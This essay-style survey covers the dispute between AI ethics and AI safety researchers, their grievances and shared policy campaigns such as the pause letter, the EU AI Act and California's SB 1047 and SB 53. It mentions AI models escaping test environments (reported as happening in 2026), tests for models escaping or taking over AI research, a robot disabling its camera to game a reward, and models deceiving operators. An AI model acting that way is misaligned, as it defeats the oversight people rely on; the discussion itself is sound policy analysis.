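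The argument about power would still have force if AI did threaten everyone. The rest of Bender's case depends heavily on her judgement that AI does not, which has become harder to defend since OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments. The phrase "stochastic parrots" describes how language models work, but it does not limit what they can do once somebody connects them to other machines. Her comparison of doomers with boosters is also open to Brennan's objection to the TESCREAL argument, that people who share a forecast can want opposite policies.

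### Grievances on each side

Bristow and colleagues withheld seven of their references, partly to protect individuals and partly to keep attention on the conflict as a whole. That was considerate, but people with a grievance usually want to talk about what a particular person or company did.

The best-known case is Gebru's. She recounts in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) that Google told its employees to take their names off a paper about the dangers of large language models. She offered to comply if the company reformed its review process and disclosed who had criticised the paper, and said she would otherwise consider resigning. Soon afterwards she learned she no longer had a job. Google maintained that she had resigned, but the head of its AI division later apologised for how the company had handled her departure. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported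 that within two weeks more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition in protest.

Google also forced out Margaret Mitchell, another leader of its AI ethics team. Rumman Chowdhury, who had defended Gebru, later led an ethics team at Twitter that found bias in the company's software. Twitter eliminated the team after Elon Musk, who is known for warning about the dangers of AI, took over in 2022.

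When Hinton left Google in May 2023 and warned that AI might take over, these researchers saw newspapers treat him as a man of conscience. Mitchell told Fortune (2023) that she was upset he had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power there. Meredith Whittaker had organised Google employees against a military contract and says the company pushed her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. She went further in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, saying that staying silent means "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns".

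Hinton had made matters worse by telling CNN that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker wanted solidarity, but Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had not dealt with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment on her departure because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

Technology companies, not AI safety researchers, ended these jobs, and Hinton was known for building neural networks rather than for working on safety. But AI safety gained a great deal from his fame, and Bristow and colleagues report that some people in the field gloated over the media attention. Researchers who had given earlier warnings and suffered for it understandably felt that the credit had gone to the wrong people.

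AI safety researchers complain mostly of ridicule and accusation. Critics have called their concerns pseudo-religious, a fetish and "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with real ones. Häggström quotes Whittaker calling existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Some safety researchers feel they have been punished professionally as well as socially for raising the subject in good faith. They particularly resent the charge that their work descends from eugenics, which they consider false and which would disgrace them if people believed it.

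Losing a career is usually worse than being mocked, so these grievances do not cancel out. They also need different remedies, since critics can stop ridiculing people immediately, but Gebru and Mitchell would need somebody to acknowledge what happened. The resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 gave AI ethics researchers a chance to offer the kind of support that Whittaker had missed, without having to accept any claim about extinction.

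### Respect with conditions

Bristow and colleagues believe that only a minority reject bridging altogether, though they give no figures. They think many more would support it in return for reasonable concessions. Some AI ethics researchers want AI safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies and so helps enable the harm those companies do, whether or not the danger is real.

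Making civility conditional works poorly, because each side can always find an insult that seems to release it from the obligation. An argument should also get a fair hearing regardless of what else its author has admitted. Credit is for work already done, so Gebru's warnings about language models deserve it even from a safety researcher who rejects her later essay on TESCREAL. But people can reasonably make cooperation conditional, for example by refusing to sign a joint letter or share a platform until the other side has given some ground.

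A safety researcher can easily accept that a frightening warning may also advertise a company's product, since that has no bearing on whether the warning is true. It is harder to agree that such warnings enable harm, because critics haven't measured the effect. Agreeing just to join a coalition would be a small lie.

In return, safety researchers could ask their critics to acknowledge that most people who warn of extinction mean it. The two admissions are compatible, because a sincere warning can still be good for business. If each side made its admission, they could argue about the effects of the warnings without calling each other liars or dupes.

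### Criticising motives

Häggström's essay shows how hard mutual respect is even for someone who wants reconciliation. It ends by calling on AI ethicists and AI safety researchers to unite, but in the section before that, he speculates about the psychology of AI ethicists who dismiss the danger.

He starts from the case for existential risk, which he sets out at length and considers strong. He says that critics rarely explain what is wrong with it, and that when they do, their objections usually fail. He infers that something other than argument must sustain their view and suggests three contributing factors, two of which concern the ethicists themselves. One is that speakers who habitually open their talks with jokes about the *Terminator* films may come to believe that the subject is silly. The other is that many AI ethicists, he thinks, see society as a conflict between privileged and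 marginalised groups, so they struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone and accept even weak evidence against it.

To his credit, Häggström calls this the most speculative part of his essay, and he argues that his opponents are wrong before he explains why they might be. C. S. Lewis, in his essay on "Bulverism", considered that the minimum. But the explanation is needed only if the critics lack good arguments, and his main example is one of his own panel debates. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had published a detailed case against prioritising extinction the year before, and the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* had appeared the previous month. Häggström might find both unconvincing, but anyone who finds them convincing has a reason to disagree with him that isn't psychological.

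His second suggestion also has a counterpart on the other side. Chowdhury told Rolling Stone that people who fear extinction tend to be rich, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, and therefore think the biggest problem is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon. Either account could correctly explain why people hold their views without showing whether the danger is real. Both are also hard to rebut, because a privileged person or an ideologue would be expected to deny that privilege or ideology had shaped their views.

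Motives do matter when the public has to take somebody's word. If a company reports that its own model is safe and outsiders can't check, its financial interest is a good reason to doubt the report. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* raised this worry about evidence from AI companies. It is also fair to criticize conduct that contradicts a public position, because critics can document it and the company can respond. Rolling Stone, for example, cites a report that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law while its chief executive was publicly warning of extinction.

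Schneier on Security (2023) tried to "decode the motives" of each camp from its vocabulary, noting that one speaks of safety and another of ethics or integrity. Vocabulary is much weaker evidence of motive, because people often pick up the words of their field from teachers and colleagues. A graduate student who says "safety" may have no stake in any company.

Whittaker criticized both Hinton's conduct and his motives. She said he had not supported colleagues who were taking risks, a claim he could respond to. She also suggested that he really feared a world in which men like him were no longer the most powerful. Only Hinton could know whether that was true, and he had no way to prove it wasn't. This second criticism gave him a reason to stop listening, even though the first might have led to an apology.

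Häggström's third factor, and the most useful, is how his own side has defended its work. Many AI safety researchers, including him, have appealed to the vast number of people who might live in the distant future. He still thinks the argument is sound, but suspects that it has led AI ethicists to believe the matter isn't urgent. He is now less keen to use it in public and prefers to say that AI might kill people who are alive today. He can make that change without persuading AI ethicists to accept his account of how they think.

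## Agreeing on measures while disagreeing about worldviews

Presentists and futurists can look for overlapping interventions, which are measures that both factions support, possibly for different reasons. Neither side has to discuss or understand the other's reasons. A presentist might want companies to report AI accidents so that injured people can claim compensation. A futurist might want the reports because small accidents could give warning of a large one. They can draft the rule together without discussing superintelligence.

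Baum argued that if an activity helps with both near-term and long-term AI, both positions recommend it, so nobody has to choose between them. He thought the best opportunities for societalists would generally be of this kind because they require no compromise or sacrifice. Besides changing the field's norms, he proposed technical research and policy.

### Research and rules that serve both

Baum's example of technical research was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei, then at Google, and several colleagues described ways that machines can cause unintended harm. They imagined a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, the robot might switch off its own camera. Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

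Software that people already use has similar faults. A program meant to predict crime may learn from arrest records, which depend partly on where police patrol, so it pursues the wrong target much as the robot does. Futurists fear the same mistake in a machine too capable for anyone to stop. Amodei's team wrote about near-term harms, but he said in an interview that the problems mattered for long-term AI too, which made the distinction unnecessary. He also said people from both factions had praised the paper.

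Praise is weaker evidence than Baum suggests, because it commits no one to anything. Amodei and his colleagues mentioned fairness and privacy only as related problems outside their main list, so a presentist who cares most about discrimination could admire the paper and still find that priority missing. Better engineering also can't settle whether a court should use such software at all.

Baum expected policy debates about near-term AI to prepare governments for later systems. Questions about self-driving cars and military robots had already led legal scholars to learn some of the technology. New rules would also create government jobs for people who understand AI, and they could stop officials from mistakenly restricting useful systems or allowing harmful ones. Baum pointed to fellowships that place scientists and engineers in government temporarily, and wanted permanent posts as well.

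Governments were slow to hire AI experts. Arnold and Toner (2024) reported in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that even the main US agencies carrying out President Biden's executive order on AI were typically short of money and of staff who knew the subject.

Baum also considered the common worry that technological change will make any rule obsolete. His answer came from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, who favoured general wording, such as a duty to choose whichever AI design is more beneficial to society. Such a rule could survive many changes in technology, but only by leaving enforcers to settle the factions' dispute. An inspector comparing a design that is fairer to defendants with one that is easier to shut down would have to decide which benefit counts for more.

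### Reasons to value the other side's work

Even where the factions don't agree on any measures, each may benefit from what the other knows. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that futurists should pay attention to present issues because the research, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. For instance, an agency that learns to inspect hiring software may one day inspect far more powerful systems. Presentists could benefit from futurists' forecasts and contingency plans. A group fighting biased hiring software would want to know what software employers will be able to buy in five years.

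Neither reason requires anyone to change their moral priorities, but they are not equally strong. Futurists gain influence over the outcome they care about most, while presentists gain information, which helps them only if the forecasts are good and cover ordinary harms as well as catastrophes.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) makes the more definite proposal that the factions cooperate on selected AI policies while keeping their different perspectives. The proposal is based on the incompletely theorized agreement, Cass Sunstein's term for cases in which judges agree on a decision but not on the theory behind it. People may likewise agree to protect an endangered species because God made it, because it might yield a medicine, or because animals have rights. Stix and Maas accept that such agreements are brittle, work best as a stopgap, and can produce principles too vague to guide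 anyone. The agreements are brittle because each side supports the policy for its own reasons. For example, a presentist who wants accidents reported so that victims can be compensated would lose interest in a reporting rule if a government found a way to compensate them without reports, while a futurist who supports the rule for other reasons would not.

Prunkl and Whittlestone argued instead that researchers would understand each other better if they spelled out the beliefs behind their priorities. They noted that people in the same camp often have different reasons for joining it. One person works on current systems because they put people alive today first, another because they think advanced AI is too hard to predict, and a third because they think today's problems are as serious as any that may come. Members of each faction therefore already agree, without saying so, to leave some of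 their reasons aside, and both factions have lasted for years. People can also cooperate while being open about their beliefs, since they can explain them without requiring anyone else to accept them.

### When a shared measure beats a trade

The factions can either support overlapping measures or trade, with each helping the other get what it most wants. Baum accepted trades but preferred overlapping measures. Whether he was right depends on how much the factions value the measures they share.

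Suppose that a legislature has time to pass two of four measures, and that each faction scores them as follows.

| Measure | Value to presentists | Value to futurists |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of AI systems | 6 | 6 |
| Public reporting of AI accidents | 5 | 5 |
| Ban on risk scores in criminal sentencing | 10 | 0 |
| Cap on the computing power used to train AI | 0 | 10 |

If the factions campaign for audits and accident reports, each gets 11 points. If they trade, with the presentists getting their sentencing ban and the futurists their cap, each gets 10, so the overlapping pair is better for both. Either faction would do better still with its own favourite plus audits, but the other would then get only 6.

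Now suppose that industry lawyers weaken the audits, and both factions lower their score for the audits from 6 to 4. The overlapping pair is then worth 9 to each faction, so the trade is better.

In general, a faction should prefer the overlapping pair when a + b > f + g, where a and b are the values it gives the two shared measures, f is the value of its own favourite and g is the value of the other side's. Modest changes in g can change which option is better. If each faction thought the other's favourite would do a little good, worth 2 points, the trade would be worth 12, more than even the original audits. If each thought it would do some harm, worth −3, the trade would be worth only 7, less than even the weakened audits.

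Trades also depend on trust, because whichever faction gets its favourite measure first can then abandon the other. This is less of a problem with measures both factions want anyway, since neither has a reason to abandon them. Suppose the weakened audits are on offer and the presentists must wait until after the cap has passed for their sentencing ban. If they think the futurists will keep their promise with probability p, the trade is worth 10p to them, and they should refuse it unless p is above 90 per cent. After years of accusations of bad faith, few people in either faction would put it that high.

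Baum's preference is therefore sensible for factions that distrust each other. But no shared measure in the example scores more than 6, while each faction has a favourite worth 10. A measure that both factions can accept may not be a priority for either, and a coalition that passed only such measures for ten years would still not have banned the risk scores or capped the computing power.

### Agreeing to test AI, but not on what to test

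Model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, look like an ideal measure for both factions to support. Hardly anyone in either faction opposes them, and Arnold and Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave a good reason for both to want better ones. When they wrote, companies did most of the detailed testing of their own systems, relied on people trying to make a model misbehave, and had few methods that anyone else could repeat, so their marketing departments could easily pick out the flattering results.

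The agreement weakens when someone has to write the test. Futurists want to know whether a model could help make a biological weapon, escape the computers it runs on or take over AI research. They want the answer before release, or even before training finishes, because afterwards may be too late. The Computing Community Consortium, an American association of computing researchers, wants evaluations to assess trustworthiness, reliability and effects on society in the places where people use AI. It also wants the affected communities to lead in defining the problem. A laboratory can't run such a test the week before a launch, because the effects depend on which employers or courts buy the system and how they use it.

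These choices can change how much each faction values a shared measure. If the auditors in the earlier example spent all their time on dangerous capabilities, the futurists might raise their score for audits from 6 to 8, while the presentists might lower theirs from 6 to 2. Accident reports would still be worth 5 to each, so the overlapping pair would give futurists 13 points and presentists 7. The futurists would want to keep the pair and the presentists would want the trade, although both could still truthfully say that they support independent audits.

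People who agree on what to measure can still disagree about what the results show. In late 2025, several forecasters with opposed views of AI's future published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All of them expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, standard tests of AI ability, within a few years. Two of them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, thought this would reveal little about whether AI could do the corresponding jobs. The others also saw a gap between benchmarks and real work but thought it was smaller, and they treated some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI was to automating AI research.

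A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks where success is easy to check, and that AI's performance on open-ended work is falling further behind. They plan regular tests on long, messy tasks. In the first, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. Someone who thinks progress comes mainly from the checkable parts of research could accept that result and remain just as worried.

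Designing an evaluation requires some theory of how the harm would happen, so it is hard to leave worldviews aside. Worldviews matter much less in deciding how testing is organized. Both factions can want outsiders to have access to models, companies to publish their results, and auditors to use methods that others can repeat. They could realistically agree on a well-funded system of independent testing in which different groups run different tests, though they would still have to argue about how to divide the budget.

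### Diluted goals and guarded language

The worries people raised about dilution and candour in Futerman's proposed coalition also apply to narrower agreements. One critic expected testers from the two camps to agree that evaluations matter but disagree seriously about which to run.

A defender of the coalition replied that they could run both kinds of evaluation, and that both would benefit from more demand, money and infrastructure for evaluations. Futerman agreed and added that every extra test would be another hurdle for AI companies, slowing them down and bringing them under more control. The first reply works when the total budget grows. Futerman's addition would appeal only to people who want AI companies to slow down, so it brings back one of the disagreements the strategy was supposed to avoid.

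A campaign for a single measure is less likely to dilute a group's goals, because it has a definite end. But if the shared campaign is what attracts donors and meetings with officials, the group may drift towards whatever its allies can also support, without ever deciding to give up its main goal.

A defender of coalitions granted that guarding one's words around allies was probably harmful, but replied that the critic had not shown coalitions make people think worse overall, since allies also bring knowledge that a group would otherwise lack.

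Agreeing on measures should in principle make it easier to be candid, because nobody has to pretend to share the other side's reasons. Allies can even benefit from disagreeing in public. Arnold and Toner observe that unlikely allies can have unusual influence in Washington. A senator will notice when one witness calls superintelligence a myth, another calls it imminent, and both ask for the same law. If the witnesses hid their disagreement, they would no longer look like unlikely allies.

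Researchers may be tempted to be less than candid when their work has both an everyday use and a distant one, because the everyday use is easier to explain and more respectable. Baum had earlier proposed dealing with long-term catastrophic risks, including climate change, by appealing to people's interest in near-term benefits. Mentioning a real benefit isn't dishonest, but a presentist who learns that a colleague's work on medical software was mainly practice for controlling superintelligence may feel used, even if the software is better for it. Researchers can avoid this by stating both purposes from the start.

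### What recent attempts agreed on and left out

When Arnold and Toner wrote in August 2024, they thought the quarrel between "doomers" and "ethicists" was clearing the way for industry lobbyists. After talking to advocates with many different views, they proposed six measures that each side could support for its own reasons. For example, the US government could refuse to buy certain AI systems unless an independent auditor had certified them, and it could create a body to oversee AI auditors like the one that oversees the auditors of public companies. Investigators with legal powers, rather than volunteers, would track accidents. Developers of unreasonably risky AI would be liable for the damage it causes.

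Arnold and Toner admit that the measures would be hard to achieve and are not a comprehensive agenda. They describe presentists as worried about surveillance and the treatment of the workers who label data, but none of the six measures deals directly with either. The measures also don't limit how powerful an AI a company may build. Their list is a fair example of what the two sides still share once each side's favourite measure is left out.

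The 2025 joint article came from people who disagreed much more sharply about the future. Three of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor had published a rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in the same month. It compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually, and objected to treating AI as something like a separate species.

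Both sides thought the gap was large. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, called its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". It expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about its limits would be irrelevant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a middle ground was hard to find and said that it is difficult to understand one worldview while committed to another.

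Yet when CSET brought some of the authors together for two days in July 2025 to find strong disagreements about the near future, they were all surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, another participant, then drafted the article, and the others revised it until it represented their views. It lists eleven points of agreement, about half forecasts and half policies. For example, they agreed that strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would not be normal if it arrived within the decade.

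| Attempt | What its authors supported | What it left out or left unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Toner, 2024 | Expertise in government, better measurement, independent audits, accident tracking, disclosure, liability | Limits on how powerful AI may become, surveillance, the treatment of data workers |
| Asterisk, 2025 | Alignment research with other safeguards behind it, no AI control of critical systems, transparency and audits, expertise in government, wider use of AI, a watch for secret leaps in capability | How fast AI will advance, what benchmarks show, whether safeguards can work without alignment, discrimination |
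| Kapoor and colleagues, 2026 | Many kinds of defence with resilience at the centre, reform of institutions, open-ended tests of AI | Slowing AI as the main protection, and preserving existing institutions for their own sake, both of which they reject |

Independent audits, disclosure and government expertise appear in both of the first two lists, which suggests that people looking for an overlap keep finding the same one. These measures mostly help people learn more about AI, and they are easy to agree on because each side expects the new information to prove it right. A presentist expects accident reports to be full of wrongful arrests and denied loans, while a futurist expects them to show models deceiving their operators. The reports won't match what at least one side expected, and the two may then disagree about what to do. The agreement would still be worthwhile because they would be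 arguing about the same evidence.

Disclosure can also serve one side more than the other. Encode AI's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen* describes a 2026 law that requires large AI companies to set safety standards and be more transparent. As the title suggests, the main concern was catastrophe.

Two of the joint article's policies go beyond gathering information. Its authors all opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control over things like nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. A presentist who regards AI as unreliable and a futurist who regards it as potentially treacherous can both fully support that ban. Their agreement may not last, because the *AI 2027* authors think handing important decisions to AI could make sense once somebody has rigorously shown it to be safe. The group also agreed that it would be dangerous for a company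 to rapidly improve its AI in secret, even though they disagreed about whether such improvement could lead to superintelligence.

The article is good evidence that people can support the same policies while holding opposed forecasts, but weaker evidence about presentists and futurists as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor were known for criticising exaggerated claims about existing AI, but they said they had shifted their attention away from its present and near-term effects. None of the eleven points is about discrimination or who bears the harm. The disagreement in the article is about how soon AI will transform the world, a question that evidence may eventually settle. The article leaves out the factions' moral disagreement.

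Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's 2026 article announced a new research organisation and set out its founders' common position, rather than a compromise between opponents. It is relevant to reconciliation because they tried to combine what each side takes seriously. They accept that advanced AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For instance, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how to make testing quicker without treating the present rules as irrelevant or sacred.

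Their main candidate for a shared measure is resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) contrasts resilience, meaning society's capacity to adapt to AI, with the many existing policies that try to identify dangerous abilities in AI systems and control who can use them. Resilience matters most if those abilities spread anyway. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives examples such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, medical treatments, and better computer security for organisations that cannot afford much of their own.

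Several of these measures would be worth having however AI develops, so a presentist can support spending on them without believing any forecast. Cleaner air in schools would reduce the spread of ordinary flu as well as an engineered virus, and a small hospital needs protection from criminals whether or not they use AI.

But resilience may be nobody's favourite, which also fits the pattern of the scoring example. Air filters don't help a defendant whom a court's software has wrongly flagged. *AI 2027* predicts that safeguards other than alignment will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so a futurist who agrees would see better computer security as a way to gain time at most. Presentists may also dislike the idea that the public should prepare for harms that companies could avoid causing, especially when a foundation with OpenAI's name makes the case. Liability would answer part of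 that complaint, since a company that had to pay for the damage would have a reason to prevent it.

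## What happened when both sides campaigned on the same issue

Many proposals for cooperation assume that presentists and futurists would have more influence together than apart. Stix and Maas make this assumption explicit, and expect policymakers to take experts seriously if they present one agreed proposal but to treat them as competing interest groups if they quarrel in public. They also thought in 2021 that time was short, because early ideas about how to govern AI could soon become hard to change. If they are right, the factions have a practical reason to cooperate even if they still dislike each other.

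### Three precedents from other technologies

Stix and Maas support the assumption with three historical cases, the first of which is a failure. In 2003 Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of molecular machines that build things atom by atom, argued in print with the chemist Richard Smalley, who thought such machines were impossible. Media coverage reduced an uncertain field to two irreconcilable camps, and Stix and Maas think nanotechnology researchers missed a chance to interest politicians in responsible development.

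The other two cases are successes. In 1975, biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar and agreed on standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Their openness encouraged a wider debate about the technology. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists campaigned against missiles built to shoot down other missiles, which they thought would make nuclear war more likely. They agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with American officials and Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas credit them with preparing the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

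The nanotechnology case is the weakest. In December 2003, the month the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology and provided for studying its effects on society. The quarrel may have done damage, but Stix and Maas don't name a measure that failed because of it.

At Asilomar, the organisers made agreement easier by focusing on laboratory safety and leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The scientists were also mostly making rules for their own work, so they did not have to overcome opposition from an industry. The opponents of missile defence faced powerful resistance, including from scientists such as Edward Teller, but they already agreed with each other that missile defence was a mistake. Washington and Moscow also had their own reasons to avoid an expensive arms race.

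These successes suggest that experts who agree can be influential, but they didn't involve two groups with different fears joining forces. Three chosen examples also can't show how often united experts fail. For instance, many atomic scientists wanted international control of nuclear weapons in 1946 but did not get it. Campaigns about AI are a more direct test.

### The pause letter and the reply

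In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter, which philosophers discussed in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), also made other demands, including new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and help for people whose jobs or democratic institutions AI disrupts.

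Many presentists wanted much of what was on that list. The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and within days four of that paper's authors, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these recommendations. In a longer passage, which Axbom (2023) quotes in *I also urge you to read this just-published message*, they object to the institute itself as a longtermist organisation aligned with a vision of enhanced posthumans colonising space.

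The four authors wanted regulators to concentrate instead on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices, according to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

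The two sides agreed on some measures but still could not sign the same letter. An incompletely theorized agreement works only if each side can keep its reasons out of it, and the institute had put its reasons at the top. Anyone who signed appeared to endorse a warning about nonhuman minds that might replace us. The four authors might have signed a letter that listed only the regulations, but given their objection to the institute, they would probably have hesitated even then.

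Other people signed despite such doubts. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The signatories wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and damage to the environment. The sample is small and leaves out everyone who refused to sign, but the study shows that many people with presentist worries were willing to sign a futurist letter, even though the best-known AI ethics researchers were not.

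Silicon Valley did not heed the letter's call for a pause (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025). Peter Reiner, a psychiatry professor and one of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought the letter had given companies some cover for being cautious, but he admitted that nobody could know. The letter did attract enormous attention, and coverage of it included the disagreement among experts.

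### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

Two weeks after rejecting the pause letter, Gebru was campaigning for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, which the Future of Life Institute also wanted. The European Commission's draft regulated AI by its use. According to the Mozilla Foundation, this effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose models, which have no single intended use, from several of the law's requirements. If a company used such a model to screen job applicants, it might be held responsible for the model while the developer might not.

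In April 2023, Gebru and Alex Hanna of DAIR, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, and researchers from Mozilla, Hugging Face and elsewhere published the *GPAI Policy Brief* against the exemption, with 57 other signatories. They wanted the law to cover these models throughout their life cycle. They also warned lawmakers not to fit the rules too closely to current concerns, since ChatGPT and its rivals were "just the tip of the iceberg".

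The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023), written to advise the EU's negotiators that summer, made much the same case from the futurist side. The institute praised the European Parliament for placing most of the responsibility on the companies that build general-purpose systems, because they have the money and knowledge to comply. It also wanted the law to cover more than ChatGPT, but its concern was systems that could create dangerous chemicals or make long-term plans.

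Both sides asked EU lawmakers to make the AI Act cover the developers of general-purpose models, but they did not form an alliance. Neither side had to sign the other's text or explain away the other's beliefs. Industry lobbied hard against the request. Transformer reports that Meta sent policymakers a 134-page document of proposed changes and that the French company Mistral, which had close ties to President Macron, nearly brought down the whole law. The Act, adopted in 2024, still covers these developers. They must document their models, and those whose models pose "systemic" risks must also assess and reduce those risks.

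The meaning of "systemic" then mattered to both factions. The EU left much of the detail to a code of practice, which experts, companies and campaigners helped to draft. In 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), campaigners insisted that the Act requires developers to deal with all systemic risks, even where somebody else also has a legal duty to do so. The final code, published in July 2025, specifies four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers also have to consider risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not one of the four. Both sides had won the inclusion of general-purpose models, but the futurists did better in shaping what developers of those models had to do.

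### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Support for California's SB 1047 came closer to a real coalition. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024 to require developers of the largest models to test them for critical harms, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids. Fortune (2024) reported that developers would also face annual audits and have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

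The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns for economic justice. Their joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), contains three different reasons for supporting it. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote about catastrophic threats that might arrive quickly. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action wrote about a rich industry protecting its profits. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice did not want young people to inherit the consequences of "what gets broken along the way".

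During the campaign, Calvin told KQED that people did not have to find Terminator scenarios plausible to support the bill, since hackers or foreign states could use AI to attack infrastructure. The sponsors won support from more than 70 academics, including Bengio and Hinton, along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU, the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation. More than 120 employees of leading AI companies also supported the bill, and Anthropic considered it good on balance.

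But the bill divided people who had worked together on the European brief. On 8 August Mozilla and Hugging Face, whose staff had helped lead that brief, joined the research group EleutherAI in a letter reproduced by Mozilla (2024). They supported the bill's aims and its plan for public computing power, but they thought its duties would harm people who build and share open models. They argued that no developer of a word processor can promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note, and that open models help outsiders check for bias and protect civil rights. When the legislature passed an amended bill three weeks later, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would concentrate AI in a few large companies and make it less safe.

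This presentist objection put Mozilla on the same side as the companies it usually criticises. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), a study of policy in three regions, concludes from a sample of prominent voices that the split "does not follow traditional dividing lines". Meta, Google and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, and Elon Musk supported it. The study also counts OpenAI as a supporter, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that OpenAI argued the federal government should handle national security risks of this kind.

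Opponents of the bill made good use of dissenting experts. The state's main business lobby announced in CalChamber (2024) that AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford had written against the bill, as had the renowned computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected partly because it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for high-risk decisions. Presentists often make the same objection to futurists' proposals, although Newsom was also under heavy pressure from the industry.

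Newsom then asked Li and other experts to advise on what California should do. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, but it drops the annual audits. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, so part of the coalition survived the earlier defeat. They won by narrowing their demands mostly to disclosure.

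### The fight over a federal ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI, including laws like SB 53, for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Both factions opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Kak told a House subcommittee that it would leave people unprotected from companies that were already doing harm. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which work on catastrophic risks among other things, campaigned against it, and Amodei of Anthropic argued in *The New York Times* that ten years was far too long when AI was changing so fast. They could all oppose the ban without agreeing on which state laws were worth having. It threatened both Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems and SB 53, which California was considering.

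The factions were a small part of the opposition, though. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wanted to protect children online and preserve a Tennessee law against imitating musicians' voices. Many senators disliked taking power from the states. The 99 to 1 vote is also little evidence of what each group contributed, because the ban would have lost even without most of them.

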